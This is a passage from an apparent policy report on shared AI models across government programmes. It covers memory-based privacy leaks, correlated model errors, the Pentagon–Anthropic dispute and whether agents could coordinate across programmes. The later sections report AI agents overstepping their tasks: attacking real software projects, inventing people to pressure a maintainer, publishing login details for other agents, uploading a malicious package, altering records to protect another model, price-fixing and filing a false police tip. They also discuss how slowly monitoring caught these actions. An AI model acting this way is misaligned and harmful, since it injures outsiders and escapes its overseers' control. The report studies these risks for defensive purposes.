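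Auditors could adapt the tests for cascades to search more systematically. The simplest test compares the approved ranges of every pair of systems. A pair passes if the ranges have no grade in common or if one lies inside the other. If every pair passes, the network has no cascade. This test raises false alarms because it ignores whether the systems are connected. Millen's more exact method treats the network as a graph and uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the routes that offer an attacker the least resistance. An auditor could do something similar with permissions by drawing an arrow wherever the output of one can become the input of another, then searching for routes from sensitive data to a public notice or a physical action.

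Checking systems in pairs can miss a risk that spans three of them. The pairwise test works when all data fall on one scale from less to more secret, but Millen gives a counterexample with three systems whose data also belong to different categories. Every pair passes the test, yet information can leak from the first system, move into a more restricted file in the second, and then leak from the third. The move within the second system counts as an upgrade, so it needs no attack. The whole path has a risk index of four, but each system the attacker must defeat has a resistance of only two. Government programmes resemble this case more than the single-scale one because a transformer's maintenance history and a patient's health record, for example, differ in kind and not just in secrecy.

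The shortcut of keeping only sensitive data would also discard facts that become sensitive only in combination. To find those, an auditor would have to work backwards. The institutions would name the outcomes they most want to prevent, such as an outsider learning which substations supply the depots, and then ask which facts and permissions someone would need. This requires people from every programme, because the grid operator does not know which depots matter most and the command does not know which transformers are weakest.

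### Do AI agents combine or leak information?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether agents combine harmless facts and disclose the result unprompted. They built 288 fictional cases in which several conversations together reveal something private about the user that no single conversation reveals. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, the user comes across a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list for the appointment, with instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task does not need.

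The researchers tested six memory systems with the same language model. Depending on the system, the agent revealed the complete private fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The figure was 22.9% when the agent had a full transcript of every conversation and zero when it had no history. A filter that checked each conversation separately for sensitive statements would have found little. In another test, the researchers removed the clues that connected the conversations but kept the individual facts. This could change whether the agent revealed the secret, so an auditor needs to check more than which facts an agent holds.

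These rates come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning switched off. A more capable model might follow the privacy instruction better, but it would probably also be better at making the connection. The test measured only what the agent mentioned unprompted during unrelated work. If someone had asked it to look for connections, it would presumably have found more.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studied one AI system serving a whole team, which is closer to a shared government platform. Its 265 scenarios, some from public administration, specify which facts a task requires and which users may know them. For instance, scheduling a meeting requires knowing that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task could be completed without violating privacy, but every design that reduced violations also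 made the system less useful.

When each user had a separate agent that held only that user's data, violations fell significantly, largely because the agents shared less information. Memory helped the agents leave out facts that did not belong in the task, but it also led them to reveal more information to users who should not have had it. The agents were more likely to pass on a forbidden fact if it looked relevant to the task. This matters for pooling because depot locations would look relevant to an agent scheduling repairs on the lines that supply them. Some of the violations are debatable, however, because human annotators agreed with only 80.6% of the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact.

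*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate ordinary applications on a person's computer. Twelve of them leaked information in more than half the scenarios, and several of the most useful agents were among those that leaked most. Countermeasures that required no retraining cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and raised usefulness by 16 to 23 points. This is more encouraging than the trade-off in PiSAs, perhaps because an agent with one user does not have to track what each member of a team may know. The researchers used other AI agents to search for scenarios, so the results do not show how often agents leak in everyday use. The study also left out long-term memory.

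Recent work on permissions offers more argument than measurement. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that sees an administrator's credentials while fixing a fault and later includes them in production code. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar example. Both papers point out that current benchmarks miss such failures because the agent's memory is cleared between tasks. An agent could therefore pass a separate test in each of three programmes and still carry a password from one to another.

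### What separation closes and what it leaves open

Institutions can separate their programmes' networks, memories or credentials. Each measure blocks different routes, as the table shows.

| | Information | Permissions | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Block direct transfer between systems | Stop an agent from acting on a system it cannot reach | Block the direct exchange of methods, but not a common update |
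| Separate memories | Stop an agent from recalling one programme's data in another | Stop it from reusing a password it has seen | Block saved methods, but not skills in the weights |
| Separate credentials | Stop an agent from opening another programme's files | Stop one login from working in both programmes | Little effect |
| Still open | Reports that staff carry across; data that reaches a common supplier | Requests that staff or another agent carry out | Shared updates and retrained models |

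Separate credentials do not prevent a confused deputy, because the agent that receives the request uses its own valid login. Separating two agents' memories does little if both can still read the same files. The measures therefore work best together, but combining them gives up many of the benefits of a shared system.

Some designs let programmes cooperate without showing the model all their data. Reid and colleagues describe one in which agents handle only placeholders, such as "depot 4", while a trusted program checks permissions and fills in the real values at the end. In another, an agent writes a script without seeing the data, and separate software runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any transfer to an unauthorised destination. These methods reduce leaks of particular values, but they may not stop readers from inferring information from the result,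 such as a changed outage notice.

Software updates are harder to block, because institutions need them to correct faults. A classified network can have no connection to the grid operator's network and still receive a new version of the same model. If the supplier has trained that version on material from another programme, the update can bring in a skill learned from that material without any message passing between the two programmes. The logistics command could test the new version before installing it, but it would have to know which skills to test for.

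People also carry information between programmes, often for good reasons. The UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many were already using the tools to draft policy and correspondence, according to *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026). The paper also cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which 38% of workers had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. The survey covered workers in general, so the rate among officials who handle classified material may be much lower.

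Some of these transfers break no rules. A logistics officer might read an AI summary on a classified system, conclude that one depot needs reliable power on Thursday, and send the grid operator an unclassified request that does not mention the reason. The command's log would show that the officer had read a summary, and the operator's log would show a routine request from a customer.

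## What happens when many programmes depend on the same model?

When many programmes depend on the same model, one fault, outage or legal order can affect all of them at once, even if they never exchange data. Buying from several suppliers protects a government fairly well against losing access to one company's model. It helps less against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

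### How a shared cause changes the odds

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common-mode failure, in which one weakness makes several services fail under similar conditions, from propagation, in which the failure of one service disrupts another. In the invented example, the insulation error is a common-mode failure because it misleads both the laboratory and the grid operator. If a transformer then burns out and cuts power to the laboratory, the failure has propagated.

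Reliability engineers have a simple formula for common-mode failure, called the beta-factor model. Suppose that n programmes each have a probability p of failing in a given year, and that a share β (beta) of that probability comes from a cause that strikes all of them together. The chance that all of them fail in the same year is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here βp is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the remaining term is the chance that every programme fails for its own reasons. Suppose three programmes each have a 1% chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared cause. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Three separate failures contribute 0.009³, which is less than 1 in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million, so the shared cause makes joint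 failure about a thousand times more likely.

Adding more backup programmes barely changes the result, because βp does not depend on the number of programmes, n. With ten programmes, the chance that all fail is still 1 in 1,000. Reducing β to 1% would lower it to about 1 in 10,000.

A shared cause makes failures coincide more often, but it does not increase their average number. Three programmes that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year will have about three failures per century in total, whatever β is. The timing matters little if the programmes have nothing to do with each other, but a great deal if one is supposed to compensate for another, as spare parts compensate for a bad maintenance plan.

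The formula assumes that every programme is equally likely to fail, that the shared cause disables all of them, and that all other failures are independent. It also assumes that β is known. The 10% above is only an illustration, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed the lack of established methods for modelling single points of failure as a key gap in the evidence.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. A model with so many uses is very difficult to test fully before deployment, and repairing it afterwards disrupts the work of everyone who relies on it. They add that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

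### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

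Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the two. A government that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

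Developers train their models on much of the same text, and increasingly on text that other models have produced. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that both practices could make shared failures worse.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen would have predicted a little over 2% from the correlations between pairs of models. The true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a few of those problems may have had faulty answer keys.

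Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as if they were independent. All three could be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, on a quarter, or never. An auditor who compared a government's models only two at a time could miss how often they all fail together, much as pairwise checks of computer systems can miss a leak that runs through three of them.

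*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a rough idea of what β might be for one kind of work. On 1.6% of the questions, all 15 models were wrong, while the best model was wrong on 9.5%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a β of at most 17%, because the other models were wrong more often.

Partial failures also matter. A majority vote of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, which is worse than the best model alone. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Wrong answers could therefore win the vote even when some models answered correctly, which the beta-factor formula does not capture.

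Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It compares this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a figure taken from earlier research.

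Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two models' deviations. A cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The same two models can therefore look almost independent on one kind of work and closely linked on another.

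Whether models agree too much also depends on what their agreement is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the choice of baseline, models and questions. Even two models with nothing in common would both tend to get hard questions wrong, which is a good reason to be careful about blaming shared training data for shared errors. But if a government wants one model to back up another, the backup will still tend to fail on the hard questions, whatever the cause.

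A bigger difficulty is that these studies give every model the same questions, whereas government programmes mostly do different work. A model's errors about Colombian inheritance law would not affect a fuel depot. A shared error affects several programmes only if their tasks draw on the same faulty knowledge or reasoning, as with the insulation in the invented example. β between programmes is therefore probably lower for wrong answers than the test results suggest, though it could be close to 1 for an outage at a common supplier.

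### How much does a second supplier help?

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers have now repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models. Diversity helped, but the failures were again far from independent.

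Choosing models for their differences modestly reduces errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar two models were by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, on the theory that models that produce text in similar ways will fail in similar ways. Under majority vote, groups of five models selected for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether a group will fail together. They tested models on questions with fixed answers and left agents for future work.

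A weaker model can be a better backup than a stronger one if it shares fewer failures with the main model. Suppose the main model fails on 1% of tasks. If the backup also fails on 1%, but shares half its failures with the main model, both fail on about 1 task in 200. If the backup fails on 5%, independently of the main model, both fail on 1 in 2,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument that safety techniques are more valuable if they fail independently, even if they fail more often.

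Using different models may also fail to protect the people being assessed. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected. But if several benefits offices screened claims this way, a person wrongly turned down by one office might well be turned down by the next.

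The value of a second supplier thus depends on what goes wrong.

| Shared cause | Separate copies of one model | Models from different suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Protect, if they run on separate computers | Protect, unless they run in the same cloud |
| Faulty new version | Protect, if programmes install it at different times | Protect |
| Dispute with the supplier, or an order to withdraw the model | Protect for a while, if the copies keep working | Protect, unless the order covers both |
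| Wrong answer | No protection | Some protection, depending on the task |
| Attack that exploits the model's weaknesses | No protection | Some protection, though attacks can carry over to similar models |

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government lost a major AI supplier, Anthropic, through its own decision. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and at the start of 2026 it was the only model of its kind on the Defense Department's classified systems. Under Anthropic's terms, the department could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

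The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The law Hegseth cited defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

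The department argued in a memorandum by its technology chief, Emil Michael, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases, that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential technology creates uncertainty for the people planning operations around it.

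Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic also presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and later backed away from its claim about secret access. By August, the government's remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

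The cut-off spread across very different programmes within days. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, which removed them from every agency on that shared platform. The Treasury, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs ended or suspended their use. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause work that used Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it. On 2 March, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not already have a list of what relied on Claude.

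All of this resulted from a contract dispute with one department, which the President turned into an order to every department. There was no technical fault, so an estimate of β that covered only bugs and outages would have missed this cause. The grid operator in the invented example could likewise lose its scheduler because of a quarrel between the supplier and the logistics command.

Separate copies did provide some protection. Anthropic could not switch off the deployed models, so the Defense Department could keep using them while it looked for replacements, and it gave its offices 180 days to remove them. Within two months it had signed its agreements with other companies for the classified networks. Other suppliers were willing but not ready immediately, and a backup that takes months to install cannot take over in an emergency.

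The ban was also narrower than the announcements suggested. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. But according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said in court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a military national security system. An auditor who looked only for running copies of Claude would miss code that Claude had written.

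The legal position is unsettled, partly because the government relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, finding "ample support", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted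 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

Civilian agencies can meanwhile buy Claude again through GSA.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). One of them was Claude Fable 5, the public version of a larger model called Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the administration had revoked public access altogether. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

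The episode is weaker evidence about dependence on one model than the Pentagon dispute. Fable had been available for only three days, so few programmes could have relied on it yet, and customers could presumably return to an older version of Claude. If the same order had come a year after release, programmes would have spent 19 days without a model they had built their instructions, tests and tools around.

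Switching to a competitor might not have solved the problem, because competing suppliers are subject to the same regulator. Later in June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small number of American companies at the government's request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June measures arbitrary and suspected that the earlier feud with Anthropic was behind them. The administration cited security. Whatever the motive, a programme that wanted protection from such an order would need a model it could keep running on its own computers, and permission to do so.

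### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

A technical fault can spread through a common supplier, as has already happened with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

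A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the faulty file through, and the company sent it to all customers at once. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. The Defense Department already had a comparable safeguard for Claude, because the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

If a model underestimates how quickly insulation ages, the error is harder to notice than a computer crash. The model would keep producing plausible schedules, perhaps for years, and staff in the programmes that share it would have no reason to doubt one another's results.

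### The case for one shared model

Sharing a model also has a safety advantage, because one team can test it thoroughly and every programme benefits from the result. Three agencies that each choose a different model must divide the available experts among three sets of tests. A shared model gives its users more chances to discover a fault. If the grid operator finds one and reports it to the laboratory and the logistics command, they could learn of it before it affects them.

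The formula shows when this advantage is large enough. Suppose thorough testing reduces the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, but all remaining failures are shared, so β is 1. The chance that all three programmes fail together is then 1 in 1,000, the same as in the earlier example with a β of 10%, but each programme is only a tenth as likely to fail. The shared model is plainly better on those numbers. But if testing only halves the chance of failure, to 0.5%, joint failure becomes five times more likely than in the earlier example. The choice then depends on how much worse it is for three programmes to fail together than at different times.

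*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions some of the objections to sharing a model. It doubts that using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring or lending, makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. It also warns against a hasty comparison with agriculture, where planting a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails.

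However, a model is harder to repair than ordinary software. The California court found that nobody can update a Claude model the way companies update conventional programs. The developer has to train a new model to replace the old one. Each programme must then test the replacement on its own work, because the new model may be better at one task and worse at another. Changing the surrounding instructions or filters is quicker, but each programme has its own to change.

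Different programmes can also need different repairs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Those refusals may have been sensible for the general public, but they hindered scientists who study diseases. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem for the agency without removing the restrictions for everyone else.

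Programmes that share a model can install new versions at different times. If the grid operator installs one in May and the logistics command waits until July, any new fault has two months to appear at the grid operator before the command installs that version. But during those two months, the command still has any faults that the new version corrects.

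## Could an AI system coordinate its actions across programmes?

There is no documented case of AI agents coordinating across government programmes. But in July 2026, agents in a British government test shared accounts and instructions without being told to, so part of what coordination requires already exists. A person could also cause such coordination deliberately by giving a widely used model a hidden loyalty.

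Cross-programme coordination would require four conditions to hold at once. Instances in different programmes would have to share an aim that their principals did not set. They would have to be able to communicate, or to predict one another because they run the same model. Their combined permissions would have to be enough to achieve the aim, and nobody could notice in time to stop them. For example, the grid and supply agents that protect the model's own computers would share the aim of keeping the model running. Their permissions would cover power cuts and fuel deliveries, and officials in both programmes would have to overlook the pattern for as long as it lasted.

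The chance that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that instances in two programmes share an unapproved aim, a 50% chance that such instances can coordinate, a 20% chance that their permissions then suffice, and a 50% chance that nobody notices. The result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. These figures are invented, and little data exists to replace them.

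The assumption matters most for detection. The grid operator may miss only 5% of its scheduler's ordinary mistakes, but that figure would be too low for an agent pursuing its own aim, which may offer a plausible reason for each step. The formula also shows that ruling out any one condition is enough, so a government that can reliably limit what a model can reach does not need to settle what the model is aiming at.

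### How agents shared accounts in a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

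According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In the same incident, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own login details so that others could use its account. AISI was assessing the agents independently, but they shared information and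 account access through a public website.

This is good evidence that instances can make contact without being told to. However, they shared an aim only because AISI had given them all the same task. One institution ran them all in one evaluation, and none of them held a mandate in a working government programme.

The rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But if some agents acted because of what an earlier one had left behind, the nine runs are not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also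 overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. An official who asked such an agent whether its plan would hurt anyone might therefore get an honest answer that revealed little about what it would do next.

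Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones and sometimes worse. When Anthropic simulated an incident from its own hacking exercises, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Another model simulated everything in AISI's test, so no real person was at risk. The filters were again off.

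### Do instances share aims that nobody set?

In most of the known incidents, the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It attributed the break-ins to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their targets were real.

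Recklessness alone does not give instances in different programmes a shared goal. If the grid agent cared too much about its schedule and the supply agent too much about its deliveries, each could do damage, but in pursuit of a different goal. Their aims would converge only where the same thing would help with both tasks, such as more computing power or wider permissions. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can make the same means useful. It could give agents in separate programmes a shared aim that no principal set, but the incidents do not show this happening.

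There is some evidence that models act on motives that do not come from the task. Anthropic's case studies describe models that acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to shape an evaluation. In some cases an agent altered records or mislabelled a transcript. The motive of protecting another model matters most here, because copies of one system in several programmes could each have it without any contact between them. The case studies are meant to give researchers concrete examples to measure, and do not establish how often such motives arise in ordinary work.

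A model may also act for the sake of versions other than the one running. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. Apollo warned that such reasoning could preserve bad goals, although in this case the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The reasoning also concerned successive versions of a model, whereas coordination across programmes needs instances that work together at the same time.

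### Can copies cooperate without exchanging messages?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion, where agents cooperate against people's wishes, from miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Reid and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents have humanlike intentions. This definition does not require a secret agreement, and it suits auditors, who can compare two agents' actions but cannot easily establish their motives.

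Pricing experiments show that AI agents can coordinate by watching each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4-based agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and its own results, but could not send messages to its rival. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Anthropic reports that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, took part in price-fixing in a business evaluation and rationalised it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

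Government agents could observe each other in much the same way if they could read each other's public notices or orders. However, the sellers in a market meet in every round, and the market steadily rewards both for keeping prices high. A grid scheduler has no obvious reward for cooperating with a supply planner.

Larger groups of agents can also form conventions that no one designed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but the whole group settled on one name. A minority of agents that stuck to a different name could then switch the group to it. Because the experiment rewarded agreement, it shows how a convention can spread but not why agents would form one without a reward.

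Copies of a model may not need to observe one another to coordinate. Suppose that several instances must pick the same option from a list of ten without communicating. If they choose at random, two of them match 10% of the time, and five of them all match once in 10,000 attempts. But if their shared training leads each instance to pick a particular option 90% of the time, two instances both choose it 81% of the time (0.9²), and five all choose it 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

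Anthropic's September assessment contains a real example of matching behaviour without coordination. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company in an exercise, but a real company happened to have the same name, and the model attacked it in four separate runs. Each instance made the mistake on its own, though an investigator who saw only the target's records might have suspected a joint operation.

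Those four instances had the same instructions, though. Agents in different programmes have different instructions, data and histories, which can make coordination much harder. In one experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers further trained one copy of a model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. The two copies usually failed to coordinate when they had to make way for an emergency vehicle, but unmodified copies rarely failed. Copies might also find it harder to predict each other if a laboratory trained its copy on materials science or a military command trained its copy on doctrine.

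Instances with identical weights can also reach different conclusions because of their recent context. During one of the incidents, Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh instances of the same model individual pieces of evidence from that incident without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A copy in another programme might not have agreed with the first one's reasoning, let alone anticipated it.

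Silent coordination is therefore most plausible for simple choices with an obvious answer, such as always favouring one option when two seem equally good. Keeping fuel deliveries in step with a changing outage schedule would be much harder without communication. The GitHub messages in the AISI test are the more relevant precedent for that kind of task.

### Would their permissions be enough?

Auditors could list the permissions that agents in several programmes might pool, but an agent may also acquire new ones. In the most serious incident that Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 gained access that it had not been given for the exercise. It registered an account with the main public repository for Python software and uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

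Less capable models can affect outsiders through ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, reached data that required payment or an access token, and got round the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

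In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

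Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. Claude reached the agencies' websites from outside, during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work. The agencies had not deployed Claude in these cases, and Anthropic's account does not describe instances in different agencies working together. But the cases show that an agent can act through any public form if the recipients treat its submissions as though a person had sent them. In the invented example, the supply agent could report a power fault through the grid operator's website without any permission from the operator.

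A well-configured government network would block many of these routes. The hacking incidents involved models with an open internet connection and disabled safeguards, a combination that AISI notes companies do not release to the public. An agent on a classified network could not register an account on a public website. For most programmes, limiting what an agent can reach is probably a more dependable defence than targeting any of the other three conditions, because it works whether or not the instances share an aim.

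### Would anyone notice in time?

AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and up to three days passed before anyone knew because AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation in real time. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within about an hour of that alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

Other discoveries took far longer. One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents occurred in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, found no further cases of similar severity. The police tip dates from 18 July, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police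 knew nothing of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

Whether a delay is too long depends on the action. A three-day delay might leave enough time to correct an outage plan that an engineer reviews every week, but not to recall fuel that has already left the depot.

Both organisations have since introduced faster controls. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations and tighter limits on internet access, then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human.

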